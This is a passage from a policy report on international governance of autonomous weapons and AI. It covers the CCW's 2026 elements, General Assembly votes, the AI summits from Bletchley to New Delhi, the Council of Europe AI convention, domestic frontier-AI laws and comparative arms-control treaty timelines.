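At least nine delegations, including Germany, Brazil and Cuba, regretted or questioned this decision. Some observers had disliked the paragraph for other reasons. It allowed states to keep a small number of forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception the chair had taken from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Acheson reports that in January one participant pointed out that the draft had left out that treaty's reporting duties and asked for the paragraph to be removed.

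The review of modified weapons is the clearest case of named states defeating a provision. A software update can change how a weapon chooses its targets, so a legal review done before the weapon was bought may no longer be valid. Under the December draft, states should review significant changes. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, the United States said that it could not accept this paragraph and Russia proposed deleting it in full. Britain thought the wording inconsistent, and Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central". A week later, France listed the subject among those missing from the report, and the United States listed it among those that needed more time.

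Russia also objected to "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" and suggested "must not be used", which it described as a change of style. India sympathized. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru wanted to keep "prohibited" because it made the first tier clear and matched the convention's preamble. Russia seems to have won, because Türkiye's statement the next day lists the paragraph among those with "must". The change weakens the text little, since "must not" is still an absolute rule, and Norway's delegate conceded that the two versions meant more or less the same thing.

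The disappearance of the next prohibition matters more. It covered weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit, a particular worry with systems that learn or react to one another. The United States had raised technical concerns about the paragraph and said it overlapped with others. Russia had asked to add a 2019 passage on risk assessment. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the final report fell short of existing law on this point.

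Brazil also regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been in "all the previous versions" of the draft. However, the December 2025 text did not contain them, and observers complained in January about their absence. The chair had restored the three terms by 3 September, without "explainability", after some delegations had objected that humanitarian law contains no such terms. The last round of cuts removed the three again, so the adopted report contains none of the four.

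At least one provision became firmer. Under the December wording, states "should" review new autonomous weapons for legality before deploying them. By September this had become "must", although only in line with each state's existing obligations. The United States had wanted to delete "must". Türkiye had asked for "as appropriate" because the wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which it has not joined. It accepted the final wording after declaring that it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

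Russia and the United States did not always agree. The United States had persuaded the chair to cut a statement that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". Its lawyers pointed out that some rules do depend on technology, including the CCW's own protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. Russia, which usually favored narrower text, wanted the statement back because, in its view, the law applies to every weapon even if the details differ.

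Human Rights Watch adds that the report narrowed the relevant law from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider, because human rights law still applies during war. Neither version covers police or border forces in peacetime.

On the evening of 4 September the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September and adopted the report under the previous day's date. They recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

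In November 2026 the Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules also took the issue to the UN General Assembly. Resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, in which every UN member has a vote. The committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It approved a second in 2024 by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and a third in 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour.

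The full Assembly votes some weeks after the committee, and its totals differ because attendance changes. It adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 one by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Comparing one year's committee vote with another year's final vote can therefore give the false impression that support rose or fell.

Large and steady majorities in the committee voted for the three resolutions, but the resolutions made modest requests. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one led to informal consultations in New York the following year. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), urged the CCW's parties to finish their elements and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it did not set up a negotiation. The United States voted for the first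 two resolutions but against the third.

Its text is nevertheless broader than what the CCW could agree on nine months later. The UN General Assembly affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and called for consideration of ethical perspectives. It also expressed concern about an arms race and about armed groups acquiring the weapons. In Geneva, Armenia and India asked for the text to address the diversion of weapons to unauthorized users, and Armenia noted on 3 September that the revised draft did not do so. The difference between the two texts suggests roughly how much governments gave up to seek consensus, although they may support a recommendation more readily than a text that could become a treaty.

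The number of states willing to negotiate from the chair's draft is a better measure of readiness. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 such states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). Two months later, 156 states voted for the Assembly's resolution, which mentioned "future negotiations". Many governments evidently supported negotiations in general before they were ready to commit to a particular text.

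The smaller group then grew quickly. Varella counted over 40 states at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined. By September it had 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are about 55 percent of the convention's 128 parties, which would be a majority if the convention decided by vote.

### Whether the years were wasted

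In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The talks have not met that goal. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused the leading military powers of stalling, while the Dutch foreign minister welcomed the agreement on a text. The campaigners consider the delay harmful because armies are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

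Some governments had also lost patience with the process. Varella reports that in March 2026 Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and said that "this bubble we have built" had to produce something for the real world. In September, Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. Panama doubted the value of a group that would "simply repeat the same discussions" and proposed that any such group meet for five days at most.

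The opposite view is that states now have something to negotiate from, which they lacked in both 2013 and 2021. The chair called the elements "a monumental result". The United States, though it had helped to shorten them, said an agreed characterization had "long eluded us". Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) saw a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. Human Rights Watch, which had warned against anything less than the earlier draft, still judged the final text a "sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

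Some states accepted the text but do not want it to lead to a binding instrument. Türkiye joined the consensus while stating that the group's work should not become the basis for one. Russia wants the group to remain a forum for discussion. Singapore objects that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced systems stayed out.

The argument that the talks wasted time is strongest for the years before 2024. After seven years and some sixty meeting days, the parties had eleven principles that did not describe the weapons. The chair proposed the rolling text during the second session of 2024, and the group adopted its elements about two years later. Earlier discussion probably made that possible, since delegates had already learned one another's objections and settled some of the wording. But it is hard to see why this preparation needed a decade, and the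 talks sped up once the group had a text to work on.

The elements are more useful to negotiators than the principles were. They have a structure, a description of the weapons and a list of practical measures for keeping people in control. But they limit weapons only weakly, because the remaining prohibitions largely repeat existing law and many of the additions were cut in the last week. Even before the final cuts, Norway called the 3 September draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and expected to have to improve it later.

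The deleted provisions remain in the chair's published drafts, and several governments said they would bring them back. Germany put on record that it still considers manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer an integral part of any future negotiations.

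## What have the AI summits agreed, and has any of it become binding?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 and issued a declaration at each, but none of the declarations created a legal duty. Unlike the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the summits have no mandate, fixed membership or rule for making decisions. The only treaty that sets rules for AI comes from the Council of Europe, not the summits, and it was still not in force in late October 2026. Some promises that companies made at the second summit have since become law, but only in particular states and in the European Union.

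### Four summits, four themes

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Britain's five aims: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for working together, safety measures for companies, joint research, and some attention to AI's benefits.

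All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, as did the EU. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledge that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolve to study the risks together and build "respective risk-based policies", while recognizing that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. A government could keep this promise without changing any of its policies, which probably helps explain why none refused to endorse it.

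The more practical results were outside the declaration. According to the UK Parliament statement, governments promised to develop their own safety testing, "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to let independent testers examine their next models. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published safety policies before the meeting. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute to run tests and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science.

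Testing followed, but it is still voluntary in the United States, where most leading developers are based. The government's testing center reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

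South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the theme of safety. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but not this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Governments agreed to develop proposals on severe risks before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

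The companies went further than the governments. Sixteen of them, from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable". A company would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This is the most demanding promise in the series, but each company chose its own thresholds and no outside body was assigned to check them.

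France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as its partner, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the organizers wanted to move beyond the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. They asked how countries could spread the technology more fairly, protect freedoms and use AI in the public interest. Sixty-two states, the African Union and the EU signed the closing statement, which lists six priorities, including access, sustainability and the future of work.

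China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Bruun and colleagues report that observers attributed the American refusal to the new administration's preference for deregulation. Britain cited national security and "global governance". Its refusal surprised many people because Britain had started the summit series. Some commentators thought Britain disliked the change of theme or wanted to stay close to Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked states not to sign because it considered the text too weak on safety.

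The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasized development and wider access to AI, especially for poorer countries. More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take that position and still endorse the declaration because the declaration committed governments to very little.

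| Summit | Theme | Endorsements by governments | Leading AI powers that did not endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, sustainability and the public interest | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States |
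| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access | More than 80 countries | None |

Endorsements roughly tripled between Seoul and New Delhi, but the later hosts invited many more countries and asked for support on a different subject, so the increase does not show growing agreement about safety. The next meeting will be the Geneva AI Summit 2027. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) mentions a series of preparatory events leading up to it.

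### How a host can change the subject

The host government of each AI summit picks the theme, draws up the guest list, proposes the closing text and pays for most of the event. It then passes the series on to another government, which has other interests and no obligation to continue what its predecessor began. The summits have no charter, no secretariat to keep records and no shared budget, all of which an international organization normally has. They also lack the mandate and draft text that a treaty negotiation carries over from one session to the next.

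The effects were clear in Paris. The companies' safety frameworks were due by then, but Bruun and colleagues report that the program included no clear opportunity for the companies to account for them. Bengio had finished the first full edition of the scientific report the month before, but the organizers invited him to present it only in side events, not in the official program. The six priorities of the Paris statement do not include the proposals on severe risks that governments had promised in Seoul.

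With no secretariat to check, outsiders had to work out whether the companies had kept their promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a policy. About twenty had promised to by then, including several that joined after Seoul, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The twelve included nearly all the leading American developers. The companies that had not published a policy faced no penalty beyond some criticism.

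People who had long criticized the focus on extreme risks welcomed the shift in Paris towards large models' energy use, bias and poor performance outside the English-speaking world. A series confined to frontier safety would also have had less to offer most countries, which do not build frontier models. But each host could add new subjects only by taking time away from old ones, because no permanent staff worked on the old ones between meetings.

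The summit results that have lasted are those with their own staff and money. Bengio's report continues, and governments still run testing institutes in several countries. At Seoul, leaders had promised to support these institutes and build networks between them, in a declaration that the UK government published. National budgets pay for this work, so it can continue even when a summit host loses interest, but a government can rename or redirect its own institute at any time.

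### The summits on military AI

The Bletchley series largely leaves out military uses. The Netherlands started a separate series, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. It covers all military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, logistics and advice to commanders as well as autonomous weapons. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026, five months later than planned.

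Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed the closing text at each of the military AI summits in 2023 and 2024. In 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed that year's text. The United States and China did not, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. None of the three texts is enforceable, and Horowitz and Kahn describe the usual commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with humanitarian law, as common sense.

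They attribute the fall mainly to strained relations between the United States and its allies. Governments that were unsure how Washington would treat them hesitated to sign principles it might oppose. That fits the timing but cannot fully explain the fall, because China had endorsed the 2023 text and already declined to endorse the 2024 one. Governments can evidently refuse even a voluntary commitment if it touches on military plans, and the rivalry between the United States and China gives each a reason to hold back.

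Horowitz and Kahn, who both work on military technology policy, suggest that the middle powers that founded the series continue it without worrying much about who else attends. These countries could use it to share advice on safe use with one another. The series would then be more a practical training network than a route to rules for the strongest armed forces.

The UN General Assembly has also taken up military AI. In 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and 31 states replied. A similar request about autonomous weapons that year drew 73 replies. To Bruun and colleagues, the difference suggests that states have less developed positions on military AI as a whole. In December 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against.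 Some states worry that meetings outside the UN, including REAIM, will split discussion of the subject among competing processes.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN now has two AI bodies of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports on the evidence, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Both originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled their terms without a vote, limiting both to non-military uses.

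No state had forced a vote on the initiative, but the United States rejected it in the Security Council in September 2025. It argued that global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments, and it skipped the launch of the dialogue the next day. It took part in the dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, but only at working level.

According to Tanner and colleagues, that session was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members together with the private sector and civil society. The organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is an obstacle to a safety treaty, because governments would have to negotiate it.

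The panel's first report helps explain why many countries care about capacity. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The panel also found that methods for controlling AI systems lag behind the systems' growing ability to work independently. It said that policymakers need evidence before they can act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

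The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs feared that these would politicize the evidence. The dialogue can discuss policy but has no mandate to draft anything. The General Assembly gave the panel a three-year mandate and has so far authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarize an expert meeting where some participants saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

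China has meanwhile been setting up a permanent institution, which the summits lack. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China plans to base in Shanghai. But such an agreement does not necessarily limit how members develop or use AI, and Chinese officials present this one as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

France tried a smaller format on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta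 did not sign.

The promise to share alerts is a practical addition, but the promise on testing goes little further than Bletchley, where companies had already accepted "appropriate" independent evaluation. The Paris Call also has far fewer government signatories. A small group can sometimes agree on stricter terms than a large one, but the signatories set no date or threshold.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can propose a deadline but cannot give governments a mandate, and his term ends in December 2026. A similar earlier appeal, for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, had just failed. The dialogue's only remaining session falls halfway through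 the proposed year, so governments would need to give the dialogue new powers or find another forum.

### The Council of Europe's binding exception

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organization that works on human rights and democracy, is separate from the European Union. Its earlier treaties on digital subjects include a convention on cybercrime that countries on other continents have joined. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is also open to non-members.

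The work began in 2019, four years before Bletchley. A first committee studied whether a treaty was feasible and recommended a binding one. A second committee took over in 2022 with a mandate to negotiate. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the talks, reports that European Commission officials then deliberately slowed the negotiations. The EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want the treaty to conflict with it. The Commission received its negotiating instructions in November 2022, serious bargaining started in spring 2023, and the negotiators finished in March 2024.

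The Council's ministers adopted the text that May and opened it for signature in September. The process had taken about five years, but the serious bargaining took only about one. Unlike delegates at the summits, the negotiators had instructions from the start of 2022 to produce a treaty, so they did not have to argue at each meeting over whether the result should be binding.

They were also fairly like-minded. The Council of Europe lists as participants its 46 members, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China did not take part. Only governments could join the drafting group, partly because earlier positions had leaked. Campaign groups could comment on drafts but often had little time to do so.

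Parties to the convention must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, offer people a way to complain about decisions that significantly affect their rights, and tell them when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them. Most of these duties are broad, and each state decides how to fulfil them within its own legal system.

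Three exemptions narrow the treaty considerably. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, reproduces the full text, including Article 3 on its scope:

- National defence falls outside the convention entirely.
- Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
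- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state chose otherwise. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, because Congress had passed no general law on AI in the private sector. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the United States. Under the compromise, each party must "address" the risks from other private companies. It can do so by applying the treaty's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

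Hoxtell reports that, more surprisingly, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The proposal failed because the EU's member states had not authorized the Commission to include it. So the governments that opposed a limit were not always those with the most advanced technology.

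Campaigners objected that the treaty left out companies, which design most AI systems and so are the main sources of risk. The companies' behavior supports this criticism. Hoxtell found that they saw early on that the text would cause them little trouble, and that far fewer of their representatives came to the meetings after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. But many European governments thought a modest treaty with wide membership was worth more than a strict one that few countries joined. The EU's members could accept a modest treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in their own market anyway.

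The Council of Europe's AI treaty has been slow to gain wide membership. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Other counts are higher because they count the EU's 27 members separately, as Rotenberg does in reaching 37 by January 2025. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

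The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five. At least four more parties must ratify.

Even if the convention enters into force soon, it may change little in the EU, which declared on ratifying that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The convention could matter more in countries without such a law, if they ratify it. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, calls it promising but notes that it lacks strong reporting and enforcement mechanisms. Its parties will review one another's progress at a regular conference.

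### The case for starting with soft rules

The summits look less disappointing if voluntary commitments tend to become binding later. The best-known account of why governments might start with voluntary ones is *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two American scholars of international relations. They rate an agreement by how far it obliges the parties, how precise its rules are, and how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply them. Law is "hard" if it scores high on all three and becomes softer as any of them weakens.

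Hard law makes promises more credible and gives the parties a way to settle disputes, but it is slow to negotiate and limits governments' freedom to act. These drawbacks are especially serious when nobody knows how a technology will develop, because a state might lock itself into a rule that turns out badly. A soft agreement lets governments try out a rule, learn from the results and adjust it. Reluctant governments can also join at once instead of holding up the rest. Abbott and Snidal think a soft rule is sometimes the better final result, and they do not claim that soft rules always become binding.

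During the 1980s, UN agencies introduced a voluntary procedure that let a country refuse imports of dangerous pesticides and other chemicals that others had banned or severely restricted. Governments used it for several years, found that it worked, and made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. By contrast, governments have never concluded a global treaty on forests. When they could not agree on one at the Earth Summit in 1992, they adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title.

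The voluntary chemicals procedure had definite steps, a list of substances and officials who ran it, so governments gained experience that they could write into law. The forest principles were general statements about balancing conservation with development, which gave governments less to carry out. By this comparison, the companies' promises at Seoul had a better chance of becoming binding than the governments' declarations, because it is possible to check whether a company has published a framework.

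Csernatoni criticizes what she calls "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders meet, sign something symbolic and appear to have acted, while companies choose which of many overlapping guidelines to follow. She accepts that voluntary commitments matter in the early stages of a technology but argues that the summits should have led toward binding agreements. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that governments with conflicting interests sometimes use nonbinding rules to weaken or compete with binding ones, so a new declaration is not necessarily a step toward a treaty.

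The international record so far favors the critics. No summit text has moved at all on obligation, the first of Abbott and Snidal's scales. Precision increased from Bletchley to Seoul, then fell in Paris as the theme changed. No government has given a third party authority to judge whether anyone kept a promise. Other voluntary schemes have also lost attention. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 countries updated their reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but that their leaders did not mention it in the texts they issued the following month.

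That is still weak evidence that the pledges *replaced* a treaty. They did so only if governments would otherwise have negotiated one, and the United States and China gave little sign of wanting to. Three years is also a short time to judge by, since the chemicals procedure took about a decade to become a convention.

### From the Seoul promises to domestic law

Some jurisdictions have quickly turned the companies' promises into formal codes or laws. The EU published its Code of Practice for General-purpose AI Models in July 2025, and three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks.

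| Instrument | Legal force | Main duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model above them |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Assess and limit severe risks from the most capable models |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State law | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
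| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | State law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | State law | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The EU's code makes the Seoul promises more precise. Those promises let each company decide which risks to consider, but under the code a company must by default assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Bruun and colleagues point out that the big developers were already looking at such risks, but inconsistently. By January 2026 most of these developers had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security,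 Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", and no Chinese company had signed.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show another way that it complies. The code therefore differs from a summit pledge, which a company can ignore without legal consequences.

The American laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that breaks its own safety policy may therefore be breaking the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would only have broken a voluntary pledge.

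Much less of the promise not to develop or deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk has become binding. California requires a large developer to describe its risk thresholds and how it will respond if a model reaches them, but lets the developer set those thresholds. The developer can later change its framework, including by raising a threshold, if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

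Lawmakers were also working on similar ideas before the Seoul summit, so it is doubtful how much of this began there. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the companies made their promises. A California senator had introduced an earlier bill requiring safety plans that February, though the governor vetoed it in September. The Seoul commitments probably made the later laws easier to pass, because the largest companies could hardly say that publishing a framework was impossible when they had already done it. This is close to the learning process that Abbott and Snidal describe, but it took place between companies and legislatures rather than between states.

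Unlike a treaty, these laws apply to companies that do business in the jurisdiction and do not oblige any other government to act. The legislature that passed a law can also change it without other countries' agreement. In 2026, for example, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though not its rules on transparency.

Domestic law may make a treaty easier to reach. In the Council of Europe talks, the EU could accept binding rules for companies because it was about to have its own, while the United States refused them largely because it had none. Laws in California, New York and Illinois do not change this, since only the federal government can make treaties. If Congress passed a national law on frontier AI, American negotiators would lose one of the main reasons they gave for keeping private companies out of a treaty.

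## How long do arms-control processes usually take, and how many end in treaties?

Of thirteen well-known arms-control efforts since the late 1950s, nine ended in a treaty and four have not. Five of the nine treaties took seven years or less from reaching the agenda to a finished text. The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years, longer than seven of the nine treaties took. But the nuclear test ban took seventeen years and the chemical weapons treaty twenty-four, so a long delay does not mean talks have failed.

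Most of the treaty dates below come from *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study of ten arms-control agreements. The first date is the year a body of governments took up the subject in the talks that led to the present result, excluding earlier attempts that lapsed. For landmines and cluster munitions, the second date is the year a group of willing governments set out to write a treaty, because no existing body issued a mandate. The intervals are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by almost a year.

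| Subject | On the agenda | Mandate to negotiate | Treaty | In force | Years, agenda to mandate | Years, mandate to treaty | Years, agenda to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Landmines | 1993 | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 2012 | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cluster munitions | 2001 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
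| Arms trade | 2006 | 2009 | 2013 | 2014 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1994 | 1995 | 1998 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 1958 | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Nuclear test ban | 1979 | 1993 | 1996 | No | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Chemical weapons | 1968 | 1984 | 1992 | 1997 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None | None | No | 13 so far | – | 13 so far |
| State conduct in cyberspace | 1998 | None | None | No | 28 so far | – | 28 so far |
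| Fissile material | 1993 | 1995 | None | No | 2 | 31 so far | 33 so far |
| Weapons in space | 1982 | None | None | No | 44 so far | – | 44 so far |

In seven of the nine successful cases, governments took longer to move from agenda to mandate than from mandate to treaty. The median wait for a mandate was six years, and the median negotiation took three. Bennett, who interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists, found that officials had usually worked on definitions and inspection methods for years beforehand. They then needed a favorable political moment to use that work.

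Nine of the ten subjects that received a mandate ended in a treaty. But governments tend to grant a mandate only after most of them have decided they want a treaty, so a mandate on autonomous weapons would not necessarily produce one.

### Choosing when to start the clock

How long an arms-control process appears to take depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The ban on blinding lasers took nine years if the count begins in 1986, when, according to Rosert and Sauer, Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue it. But diplomats had already discussed such lasers at a conference on the laws of war that opened in 1974, where they also considered landmines and cluster bombs.

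In 1957 a single General Assembly resolution called for an end to nuclear tests, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and a study of how inspectors could keep space peaceful. Governments adopted a treaty on space within ten years and a full test ban after 39, but they still have no treaty on fissile material.

| Subject | Later start | Years to treaty | Earlier start | Years to treaty |
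|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1993 | 4 | 1974 | 23 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 2012 | 5 | 1946, first General Assembly resolution | 71 |
| Cluster munitions | 2001 | 7 | 1974 | 34 |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 9 | 1974 | 21 |
| Nuclear test ban | 1979 | 17 | 1957 | 39 |

The median for all nine treaties is seven years, but it rises to 23 with the earlier starting dates and falls to three if the count starts at the mandate.

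The later dates are probably the fairer comparison for autonomous weapons, because 2013 also marks the start of a continuous effort. But writers often mix the two methods. Bennett puts the negotiation of the landmine treaty at about one year, which is correct for the negotiation alone, but comparing that with thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons exaggerates the difference. Counted the same way as those talks, the landmine treaty took four years.

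### Fast starts and large majorities

A fast start does not reliably lead to a treaty. Governments agreed on a mandate for fissile material within two years, faster than for any other subject except biological weapons, and have hardly negotiated since. They took longest to agree on a mandate for chemical weapons, yet Bennett counts 193 parties to the resulting treaty.

Chemical and biological weapons make a useful comparison because they reached the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks together in 1968. Britain then proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty was ready by 1972, but it has no system of inspections. The chemical treaty took twenty years longer, but it set a deadline for destroying stockpiles and created an organization with inspectors. The faster process therefore produced the weaker treaty, at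 least for checking compliance.

Large majorities at the United Nations are no better as a predictor. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the final votes in the full General Assembly:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Is there a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing an arms race in space | 177 | 2 | 1 | No |
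| Nuclear test ban | 176 | 1 | 3 | Yes, but not in force |
| Treaty on fissile material | 166 | 2 | 9 | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 | Yes, in force |

Only one of these five resolutions concerns a treaty in force, and it has the least support. The treaty's supporters wrote it without the nuclear powers, so they did not need the votes of the governments that opposed it. The resolutions on space and fissile material get far more support, partly because voting for them commits a government to very little.

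### Fissile material

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon. In December 1993 the General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty to stop countries producing it for weapons. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that now has 65 members and decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate to negotiate one.

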